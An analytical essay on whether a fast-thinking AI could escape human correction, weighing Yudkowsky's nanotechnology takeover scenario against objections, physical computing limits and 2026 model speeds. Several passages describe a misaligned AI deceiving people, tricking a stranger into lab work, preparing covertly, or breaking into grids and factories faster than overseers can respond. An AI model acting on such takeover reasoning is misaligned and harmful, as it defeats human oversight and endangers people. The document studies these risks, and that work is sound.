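| Speed relative to a person | Thinking done in one week | Calendar time for 10 years of thought | Calendar time for 1,000 years of thought |
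|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 1 year | 100 years |
| 100 times | about 2 years | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 10,000 times | about 190 years | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
| 1 million times | about 19,200 years | 5 minutes | 9 hours |

Nobody knows how much thought the design would take. If it took ten years of thought at human speed, an AI running 100 times faster could finish the design and the physical steps in about six weeks, still quick enough to surprise people. An AI running at ten times human speed would need just over a year. If the design took a thousand years of thought, only very fast AIs would pose a sudden threat.

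The claim that an AI could act before a person finishes a thought fails at lower speeds. During a two-second thought, an AI running at a million times human speed has 23 days of thinking time, but one at 100 times has a little over three minutes, and one at ten times has only 20 seconds. At the two lower speeds, a person watching the AI could still intervene. But a government that takes six months to respond gives even the slowest of these AIs five years of thinking time.

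The last stage hardly depends on the AI's speed. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe hypothetical factories, small enough to float in air, that could double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become about 5 × 10²¹ in three days. If an AI could get such machines at all, running it on slower hardware would not help much afterwards.

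### A one-day lead between rival teams

In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines a world that already has molecular nanotechnology, in which several countries race to produce brain emulations, working copies of human brains that run as software. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its emulations are flawed but sane enough to research how to repair themselves, while the rivals' emulations still suffer seizures and memory loss.

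The successful emulations run on nanocomputers at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them a little over a year of working time, which they use to reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them more than eleven years, and they reach a million times human speed. If they got no faster after that, the remaining 22 hours of their lead would give them another 2,500 years before their rivals began.

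The first upgrade takes the emulations about 417 days of their own time. At 100 times human speed, that is just over four days, so rivals who are one day behind start their own upgrade long before the leaders finish. If each later upgrade requires ten times as much thought and makes the emulations ten times faster, as in Yudkowsky's version, each also takes about four days, and the leaders run faster than their rivals for only one day in every four. At ten times human speed, an upgrade takes six weeks, and a one-day lead gives very little advantage.

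To finish an upgrade before anyone else starts, the leaders need their speed multiplied by their lead to exceed 417 days. With a one-day lead, they have to run more than 417 times faster than people, but with a six-week lead, ten times is enough. Technology companies are often six weeks ahead of their competitors, so a team could extend its lead even at modest speeds, though outsiders would have weeks to notice.

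Yudkowsky also describes a smaller advantage, in which a team finds a way to make its emulations 50% faster and keeps it secret for fifty minutes. At 10,000 times human speed, this gives the team nearly half a year of extra research, which might be enough to find another such improvement. At 100 times human speed it gives less than two extra days, and at 10 times about four hours.

The emulations in this scenario have human minds and no misspecified goal. The scenario shows how a small lead could decide who holds power, though Yudkowsky did not expect events to go that way. If the leader were instead an AI with a misspecified goal, we could use the same arithmetic to calculate how much time its rivals and overseers would have to respond.

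### Objections from Hanson and Vinge

The economist Robin Hanson debated these ideas with Yudkowsky on the blog where the essay appeared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange in a book. Hanson thought most progress consists of many small innovations from many places, with each innovator buying most of what it needs from others and selling or leaking much of what it discovers. On this view, growth could become very fast without any one project leaving everyone else behind.

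If a team produces a tenth of the improvements it uses and gets the rest from outside, making its own research 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by only 5%. For its advantage to compound as it does in the essay, the team has to produce most of its improvements itself.

Yudkowsky accepted that progress in computing had been shared, as Hanson described. People use computers to design better computers, yet no country has turned a lead in computing into control of the world. He said this was because a software company still buys its chips and electricity from others, whereas a nanofactory that could make its own parts and power supply would depend on others much less. Hanson asked whether the emulation scenario therefore assumed that a team could produce nearly everything on site. Yudkowsky replied that the team would not need to produce much, since a cubic metre of nanocomputers and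 a megawatt of electricity might run more emulated researchers than there are people in a sizeable human group.

Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to share less than nanotechnology projects, because AIs with different designs would find one another's improvements hard to use. This part of the dispute remains open, but Hanson's objection, even if correct, mainly concerns whether one project wins. Several AIs with misspecified goals could trade and keep pace with one another and still leave people behind, because trade protects people only if they, or AIs that serve them, still take part. Yudkowsky himself suggested that such AIs might reach a compromise that ignored human beings.

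The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge raised a different problem in 1993. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not. Extra time helps a mind only with problems it can make progress on, so an AI that could not design proteins at ordinary speed might still fail after 19,000 years.

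A human-level mind would gain more from speed than a dog's would, because it can write down what it learns and build on it. People went from the first cities to computer chips in about 5,000 years, but there were many millions of them, and they could test their ideas in the world as they went. A single sped-up mind could have as many years to think, but it would lack the other minds and the real-world tests. If the AI is smarter than people as well as faster, Vinge's comparison puts people in the dog's position, since they might understand the AI's methods about as well as a dog understands theirs.

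### Experiments and deliveries that keep their ordinary speed

The most serious objection to both scenarios is that they also depend on physical processes, such as cell division, chemical reactions and parcel delivery, which take just as long however fast the AI thinks.

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole. The same law applies to a project done by an AI that thinks faster than people. If thinking takes up a share p of the project's time and the AI thinks s times faster, the project goes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s) times faster. Suppose thinking takes up 90% of the time and waiting takes up the rest. An AI that thinks ten times faster finishes the project about 5 times faster, one that thinks 100 times faster finishes it about 9 times faster, and one that thinks a million times faster finishes it about 10 times faster. Once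 an AI thinks 100 times faster than people, better hardware therefore adds very little unless the AI can also shorten the waiting.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse only cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour.

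But they argue that a clever thinker can shorten the waiting too. It can find answers in old data, or replace one slow and reliable test with many quick and unreliable ones. It can test several things at once and separate the results afterwards. It can skip a test by building a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is right. It can also invent faster equipment. For instance, an AI might order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to study, so it has to wait for the laboratory only once.

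Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples vary in strength. Albert Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new observations in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say physicists had no need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. This is a good example of someone getting more out of old data. But general relativity is a compact theory about a few large bodies, and Einstein did not have to predict how thousands of different molecules would behave in a beaker.

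The Human Genome Project, their other main case, finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan. Improved equipment clearly made a large difference, since most of the mapping was done with it in the last two years. Even so, a well-funded project full of able scientists who wanted to remove bottlenecks saved only 13% of the planned time. A much more capable AI might have had the better equipment at the start, but someone would still have had to build it.

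These replies depend mainly on the AI's intelligence. Speed gives an AI more time to look for a shortcut, but whether it finds one depends on how good its ideas are and on the data from earlier experiments. The argument from fast hardware therefore also needs a reason to think the AI would be good at doing without experiments.

### How close anyone is to building nanomachines

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for nanomachines on living cells. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and they can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes follow instructions to build an enormous range of proteins. Tiny self-copying machines are therefore possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could improve on living cells, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, and because weak forces hold folded proteins together.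 An engineer could use stronger materials, such as diamond.

Some critics reply that cells are already close to the physical limits on how efficiently a machine can copy itself. If so, artificial self-copying machines could not outdo bacteria by much, and people already live among bacteria. That makes machines that overrun the Earth in days less likely, though they could still be dangerous, since an ordinary germ can cause a pandemic. Cells do not show how quickly anyone could design such a machine, because evolution took billions of years to produce them.

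The attempt to build with diamond went badly. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began collaborating on a nanofactory, with commercial versions planned for 2030. The first step was to place carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a molecular tool. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, took on the laboratory work in 2008. After ten months, his group had only a few blurred images of the surface, and it switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. In 2023, Moriarty noted that nobody had yet used a scanning probe, a fine-tipped instrument that can move single atoms, to build even a simple three-dimensional structure.

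Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) have since reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The team, at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, includes Freitas and Merkle. The researchers spread tall molecules, each tipped with a pair of carbon atoms, over a silicon surface and hold a second piece of silicon above them as a building site. They create two reactive spots on the building site and line them up with one of the molecules. Then they bring the surfaces together in steps smaller than an atom, taking an image after each step, until the carbon pair transfers to the building site.

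Cowie and colleagues drew an X from 18 carbon atoms and attached new carbon pairs to ones already in place, making chains of four atoms. They worked in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero. Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. Each molecule supplies one carbon pair, so every placement requires a fresh molecule.

Those success rates are impressive for single steps, but too low for building machines. The four steps needed to make a pattern of eight atoms would all succeed about 70% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a gear of about 3,500 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take about 1,750 placements, and each would need a success rate of about 99.96% for an even chance of making no mistakes. A builder that could repair mistakes could work with a lower success rate. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026)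 took a step toward this in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* by removing a stray silicon atom from a pattern.

The same experiments help show when thought can replace laboratory work. In Blue and colleagues' first tool, the transfer depends on which of two chemical bonds breaks. They calculated that the bonds' strengths were within 1% of each other, too close to predict the result. In practice, the tool left its carbon on bare silicon in about 54% of attempts. The researchers then replaced a single germanium atom in the tool with carbon, expecting the stronger bond to make the tool pull silicon atoms off the surface instead. It did so in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Theory was a good guide when the difference in bond strength was large, but they had to run the experiment when it was small.

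Faster computers would help only a little with the difficult cases. For some of the most accurate methods in chemistry, computing time grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as much computation. A computer a million times faster could handle a molecule only about seven times larger. Faster methods scale much better, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine what happens. An AI might find a method that is both fast and accurate, and nobody has proved that it could not.

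Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins very well without solving the underlying physics, so part of the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario has come true. But AlphaFold learned from a public collection of protein structures that took laboratories decades to measure, and no such collection exists for artificial nanomachines. Designing a set of new proteins that work together as a factory is also harder than predicting the shape of one natural protein.

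The work on silicon makes it harder to dismiss atom-by-atom construction as impossible, but it does not make a timeline of one week look plausible, because researchers with many years of experience and specialised equipment are still drawing small patterns. Yudkowsky's AI would use proteins, which avoid the need for a vacuum and extreme cold. However, nobody has shown how a protein machine would then build things from stronger materials, and an AI would probably have to fail several times before finding out.

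### Whether some other fast route would do

Yudkowsky replies that nanotechnology was only an example, and that a smart enough AI would use whatever route was open, possibly one that people had not thought of. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) answered the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that people had to invent guns. Humans had little in the way of claws or armour, and they overcame lions by inventing weapons. In the supplement on nanotechnology, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their argument does not require nanomachines, and the takeover story in their book does not use them.

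This is a reasonable warning against relying on one path being blocked, but it does not show that any of the other routes is fast, and some plainly are not. An AI that had to build ordinary factories would need months or years, and people would see the building sites. A disease that spreads from person to person needs no factory, but someone has to make and release it, and it takes weeks or months to spread. The quickest routes use equipment that people have already built and connected to computers. An AI could break into a bank, a power grid or an automated factory at close to its own computing speed, because most of the work is computation.

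How much time people would have to correct a fast AI depends heavily on what they have connected it to. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI had to trick a stranger into mixing vials. An AI with access to a robotic laboratory could skip that step and run its experiments day and night. This would shorten the physical part of the work without any change in the AI's hardware. Once the AI had already been sped up a hundredfold, laboratory access could save more time than a faster chip.

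### Problems that need no experiment

The need for experiments slows an AI more on some problems than on others. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof without a physical experiment. If 10,000 copies of an AI worked on a mathematical problem for four days, they would do a total of about 110 years of continuous work without having to wait for a laboratory.

In biology, extra copies of an AI could speed up only part of the work. They could search existing DNA databases and might find the genes for an enzyme that nobody had noticed. But to learn for certain what the enzyme does, someone would normally have to make it and test it, and extra copies would not make the cells grow any faster.

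Copies like these would work fast because there are many of them, whereas Yudkowsky's scenarios rely on serial speed. An AI could therefore get some of the same effect on ordinary chips, at least for problems that can be split into parts.

### A fast AI that does as it is told

Both of Yudkowsky's warnings about AI and nanotechnology concern an AI with the wrong goal. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that this is the wrong thing to concentrate on. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever controls it, whether a person or the AI itself, so even a perfectly obedient AI could help someone destroy the world.

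Nielsen gives the example of a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus and help release it. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and made chemical and biological weapons in the hope of bringing about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders intended. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked. A willing human helper also removes an obstacle from Yudkowsky's scenario, since the AI no longer has to trick anyone into doing the laboratory work.

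Nielsen doubts that training AI to refuse dangerous requests would work for long, because other groups, including armies, will want AI without the same restrictions, and people can remove them from a model they can download and retrain. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

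Nielsen goes further and says some research on controlling AI adds to the danger. The training that made ChatGPT polite also made it a very successful product, which drew more money into building stronger systems. He would rather people work on institutions and on defences against dangerous technologies. He says the existential risk does not depend on an AI escaping control, though he does not deny that one might.

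Nielsen is right that good goals would not be enough. But a misspecified goal adds another danger, because it can lead an AI to harm people even when none of its users wants to, and users who mean no harm far outnumber doomsday cultists. Someone who finds that an obedient AI is doing harm by mistake can also tell it to stop. Accurate goals remove much of the risk if only a few careful organisations hold powerful AI, but Nielsen's concern becomes more important if anyone can run it.

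The physical substrate also matters less in Nielsen's argument. Discussing proposals to enhance human brains instead of building AI, he writes that "the issue isn't which substrate intelligence runs on", because greater understanding would make dangerous technologies possible either way. Hardware still matters because it affects speed. He notes that anyone who can build one superhuman mind could run a million of them, each a thousand times faster. Society has usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and he worries that this would stop working if they came too quickly. Experiments and manufacturing would slow down a terrorist with an AI adviser as much as the AI itself, so in both cases the time available to respond depends on how long those steps take.

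### How much a scenario can prove

One realistic scenario in which people could not switch off a misbehaving AI in time would disprove the claim that they always could. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario does not quite do this, because nobody knows whether a crude protein machine could lead to nanotechnology within days. A slower scenario, in which an AI prepares quietly for a year with the help of people who do not know the purpose of their work, needs fewer new inventions and is harder to rule out.

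A scenario happens only if every step in it succeeds. Yudkowsky warned that a story with many details can seem more probable than it is. Five steps that each have an 80% chance of working all succeed only 33% of the time, and ten such steps 11% of the time. But an AI might have many routes to choose from. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 65%.

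The routes are probably not independent. If several of them rely on slow laboratory work, the same delay could block them all, and in the extreme case ten routes are no better than one. The chance that at least one works is then between 10% and 65%, even if the estimate of 10% for each is right. That estimate would itself be a guess because, as Yudkowsky notes, researchers have no table of past AI catastrophes like the records they use for asteroid strikes. This lack of data is a reason to be less sure in either direction, though Yudkowsky takes it as a reason to worry more.

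The timing of nanotechnology is easy to get wrong. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. In 2023 a computational physicist guessed that it was at least sixty years away at the existing rate of research, partly because placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond had been too hard. Within three years, other researchers were reliably placing carbon pairs on silicon, though they were still far from building a nanofactory. Records of how long automated laboratories take to turn a design into a working molecule would be a better basis for future predictions.

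## How fast and how dense computers can become

Yudkowsky's one-week scenario depends on an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, and his argument about nanocomputers depends on parts the size of molecules. The laws of physics allow both, within limits. However, a computer with much smaller parts might run many more copies of an AI without making any of them think faster.

### The shortest time a switch can take

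A computer changes the state of physical parts, for example by turning a switch from off to on. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each change. A part with average energy E needs at least πħ ÷ 2E seconds to reach a clearly different state, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A part with more energy can therefore change faster.

Electrons in molecules have energies of around one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A part with that much energy needs at least 10⁻¹⁵ seconds to change, so it can switch at most about 10¹⁵ times a second. Faster switching requires more energy, and 3.6 electronvolts is enough to break the bond between two carbon atoms, so molecular parts cannot switch much faster than this without breaking. A fast processor in an ordinary computer completes about 4 billion cycles a second, which is 250,000 times slower.

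The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the same formula to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its own mass. By E = mc², that energy is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the computer could perform at most 2E ÷ πħ, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations a second. Nobody knows how to come anywhere near this limit. Lloyd points out that a real computer has nearly all its energy locked up in the mass of its particles and uses billions of electrons to store a single bit.

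Lloyd's total does not depend on how many switches share the energy, because a thousand switches that divide it equally each run a thousand times slower than one switch that has it all. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* takes gravity into account and finds bounds a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation, which still allows more than 10⁴¹ serial operations a second. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, suggests that physical limits may be too remote to affect how quickly AI improves. That is true of Lloyd's bound, but heat and distance limit computers much sooner.

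### The heat from erasing a bit

When a computer erases a bit, the information must pass into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this heat is at least kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. A computer running on one watt can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

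Present chips use much more energy than Landauer's minimum. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an online essay, estimates that one transistor switch in a 2021 graphics chip uses as much energy as moving a few hundred electrons through about one volt, which is over 10,000 times the minimum.

The minimum applies only when information is lost. Landauer showed this, correcting the mathematician John von Neumann's guess that every logical operation must produce this much heat. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. An AND operation outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so no one can tell from a 0 which pair went in. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps it can undo. Such a *reversible computer* could use far less energy per step than Landauer's minimum, though it would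 have to run slowly and keep its intermediate results until it had undone the steps that produced them.

### How far a signal can travel

Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, or 7.5 centimetres in one cycle of a computer running at 4 billion cycles a second. Signals in wires travel at roughly half that speed, so a part can get a reply within the same cycle only from parts less than 2 centimetres away. At 10¹⁵ cycles a second, light travels 0.3 micrometres per cycle, less than the length of most bacteria. A very fast computer therefore has to be very small, or most of its parts will spend their time waiting for signals from one another.

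The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres. Light travels three million times faster. An artificial brain the size of a human one could therefore exchange signals internally roughly a million times faster, if its components could process them quickly enough.

The outside world would seem correspondingly slow. If an AI completes f steps a second and controls a machine at distance L with signals of speed v, it has to wait 2Lf ÷ v steps for a reply. A round trip to the far side of the Earth takes at least 0.13 seconds. For an AI a million times faster than a person, that would be like waiting 37 hours, so copies on different continents could not work closely together.

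### Computers made of rods and joints

The best-known design for a nanocomputer is *rod logic*, a mechanical system that Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Molecular rods slide back and forth, and the position of each rod represents 0 or 1. Each rod has small bumps that block a crossing rod in one position and let it move in the other. Whether a rod can move therefore depends on the positions of other rods, which is enough to make a logic gate. In 1992 Drexler estimated that a gate would occupy about 10 cubic nanometres and switch in about a tenth of a nanosecond.

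Drexler's rods slid through sleeves, and friction in the sleeves wasted most of the energy. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that avoids this sliding by using stiff links that turn on joints. Its basic part is a lock, which has two frames of links with another link between them. Pushing one frame sideways tilts the link between them, which jams the other frame. The other main part is a balance, a bar with a joint in the middle and one at each end. A clock signal pushes the middle of the bar, and locks control which end moves by holding the other end still.

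Merkle and colleagues show how to combine locks and balances into a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. A chain of locks and balances can also hold data if four clock signals push its sections in turn. Locks and balances are therefore enough to build a complete computer.

In a molecular version, each joint would be a single chemical bond. Merkle and colleagues estimate that a joint would lose about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per operation at 100 million operations a second, and a whole lock about ten times as much. The lock's loss is around 100,000 times less than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, so the computer would need reversible logic to benefit from such low losses.

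Merkle and colleagues modelled a lock that measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, and they treat it as roughly equivalent to a transistor. A single layer could hold about 1.2 billion locks per square millimetre, compared with 100 to 200 million transistors in a leading AI chip, so it would be only about 6 to 12 times as dense. Stacking layers would add far more, since a cubic centimetre has room for more than a million layers and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ locks.

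If all of those locks operated 100 million times a second, joint friction would produce about 0.4 watts of heat, but if each lock also erased a bit every time, the cube would produce at least 47 kilowatts. A computer this dense could run at that rate only if it were almost entirely reversible or had extraordinary cooling.

The locks would also be slow, running at 100 million cycles a second, a fortieth of the speed of a fast processor. Merkle and colleagues calculate that the force on the moving parts would be at most 3.6 piconewtons, while breaking a carbon bond takes about 6 nanonewtons. The force grows with the square of the speed, so it would match the strength of one bond at about 4 billion cycles a second. Several bonds could share the load, but a computer like this would probably never run much faster than an electronic one, and its advantages would be density and low energy use.

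Nobody has built such a computer. Merkle and colleagues had no working system at any scale, although they designed a test mechanism using pegboard, bolts and 3D-printed parts. They estimate that existing methods for making microscopic machines could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a chip 2.8 centimetres square, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. The molecular lock has 120,695 atoms, including 87,595 carbon atoms. Placing the carbon two atoms at a time would take about 44,000 steps. For comparison, the X that Cowie and colleagues drew had 18 atoms. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), the necessary manufacturing technology may not exist for some decades.

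### Why a fast clock does not make a fast thinker

A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while a fast processor completes about 4 billion cycles a second, or 20 million times as many. A machine with that processor would not think 20 million times faster than a person, because a clock cycle accomplishes much less than a round of activity in the brain. To write one token, a language model passes data through every layer of its network. At 50 tokens a second, a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second uses 40 million cycles per token, in which time a neuron could fire four times.

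A chip running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a 2026 news report, describes a Chinese model that uses 49 billion parameters for every token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the hardware has to read 49 billion bytes before it can write the next token. Memory that delivers 8 trillion bytes a second would take about 6 milliseconds to do this, which limits the model to about 160 tokens a second even if the arithmetic takes no time. The report gives its actual speed as 78.1 tokens a second. Developers can spread a model over more chips to read it faster, but the chips then spend time exchanging results.

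In the discussion of his essay, Cannell wrote of graphics chips, "Faster clock speed but not faster thought speed." He estimated that it would take about a thousand of them just to hold a brain-sized network in memory. Those chips could run a thousand copies at about human speed, and a million chips could run a million, but no copy would run any faster. Present models are smaller. DeepSeek's has 1.6 trillion total parameters, while Cannell puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 200 trillion.

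Cannell also argues that the brain takes very few steps to think. People recognise a picture in a tenth of a second to a second, enough time for a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. From this he infers that no AI could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. One reader objected that evolution could only find methods with few steps, because neurons are slow. A computer finding the sine of an angle in two clock cycles needs an enormous table of answers, but with 200 cycles it can calculate the sine with almost no table. Fast hardware might similarly allow ways of thinking that take thousands of steps and much less memory. Cannell replied that parallel methods usually save energy, because they move data over shorter distances. Neither could settle the question for general reasoning, because nobody knows the best method for it.

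Amdahl's law, applied earlier to laboratory work, also shows how the effect of faster processors differs from that of more processors. Suppose a share p of the work can be divided among N processors, each s times as fast as the original. The work then runs s ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N) times as fast. If 95% of the work can be divided, a thousand processors at the original speed make it run about 20 times as fast, and a million give almost no further gain. Making every processor a thousand times as fast speeds up all of the work by a factor of a thousand.

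The difference between a thousand parallel copies and a thousandfold speedup is small for work that divides almost perfectly, as Cannell considers AI training to do. It is large for a negotiation or a long proof, where each step depends on the one before. Serial speed also matters when a task has a deadline. Yampolskiy mentions an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

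### How fast the models of 2026 write

Developers measure a model's speed in tokens written per second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second, and an ordinary typist types about 40 words a minute, or about 0.9 tokens a second.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another 2026 news report, gives a speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and about 2.5 times that in fast mode. Specialised chips allow faster speeds. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, with memory spread among its processors so that data travels a shorter distance. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens a second on these chips, 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference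 Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives a top speed of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, on Groq chips.

| Model | Tokens a second | Compared with reading | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 10 times | 59 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 15 times | 88 times |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 25 times | 150 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 140 times | 840 times |
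| Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips | up to 3,431 | 640 times | 3,900 times |

Typists are often slowed by thinking, so neither comparison quite measures speed of thought. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) estimates that people think at about 10 tokens a second. Models write out much of their reasoning, so their writing speed is a fair guide to how fast they think. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol thinks up to 75 times faster than a person and can do about 17 months of thinking in a week. The estimate is rough because a model may need many more or many fewer tokens than a person to solve the same problem.

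The fastest models are not the most capable. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest intelligence score, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Luna at a low reasoning setting is the fastest, taking 0.6 minutes per task. Users usually have to wait longer for the best answer, although specialised chips can speed up large models too, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

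### Whether brains have left any room for improvement

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, because neurons pump thousands of ions to send each signal. Cannell thinks the brain is instead within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. If he is right, engineers will have little room to improve on the brain's efficiency, and AI that matches people will arrive when ordinary chips have nearly stopped improving. He therefore expects a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does.

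Cannell argues that a switch using only Landauer's minimum energy would be wrong about half the time, and that a reliable one needs up to one electronvolt. He then counts a similar amount of energy for every nanometre of wire, because an ordinary wire loses energy along its whole length. He estimates that sending reliable signals through the brain's wiring would take about a watt. He adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, the connections where neurons combine signals, assuming the larger ones are about as precise as 8-bit multiplication. The brain uses around 10 watts, or five to nine times the total, which is within his factor of ten.

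Cannell explains the slowness of neurons in the same way. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so an equally efficient artificial brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. He calculates that 10 megawatts in something the size of a head would make its surface hotter than the sun's.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) challenges the first steps of Cannell's argument. A reliable switch needs more energy to hold a bit, but a computer can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A digital computer could multiply two 8-bit numbers using about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's figure for an analog device like a synapse is around 6,000. Cannell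 replied that he meant ordinary irreversible computers and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" from then on.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that the figure for wires is wrong even for ordinary computers. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch, so chips use the same voltage in their wires, although about 0.7 millivolts would carry a clear enough signal. Energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage would reduce losses by a factor of roughly half a million. To use it, engineers would need either billions of tiny devices to raise the voltage at the transistors or a new kind of switch. Byrnes knows of several approaches that should work in principle but doubts that they will be in commercial chips soon.

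Two physicists who study computation also doubt that the brain is near its limits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its length, and expects it to be very far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel observes that most of the brain's heat comes from processes unrelated to computing, such as maintaining cells.

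Cannell's argument is strongest as a claim about the next few years of ordinary chips. It does not show that nanocomputers would be little better than brains, because the molecular designs are reversible and avoid the energy losses he counts. He considers reversible computers impractical for now because hardly anyone works on them, and the fact that no working molecular lock exists supports him. But this is an engineering problem, which an AI that was good at engineering might solve.

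We can also infer little about speed from the argument. A brain that uses 10 watts for a year consumes about 88 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about nine dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An equally efficient brain running a million times faster would do the same year of thinking in 32 seconds, for the same nine dollars. It would need a 10-megawatt supply, which is small for a data centre. Removing the heat is harder, but coolant can be pumped through a machine, whereas Cannell's calculation assumes that the machine cools through its surface. One reader calculated that water rushing through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts. Several others said that AI does not have to be efficient anyway. Birds fly further than aeroplanes on the same energy, but airlines care more about crossing the Atlantic quickly.

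### What a million-fold speedup would take

A rough calculation shows how fast a language model like today's could run if it never had to wait for memory. Suppose it has 100 layers, each layer takes 100 arithmetic steps that have to happen in order, and signals have to cross the computer ten times per layer. Each token then takes 10,000 steps and 1,000 crossings.

On a chip 20 centimetres across running at 2 billion cycles a second, the steps would take 5 microseconds and the crossings a little over 1 microsecond, so the model could write about 160,000 tokens a second. That is more than 200 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and, by Cannell's estimate, 16,000 times faster than a person thinks. Ordinary electronics could therefore run models much faster than it does now if engineers could place enough memory close enough to the processors.

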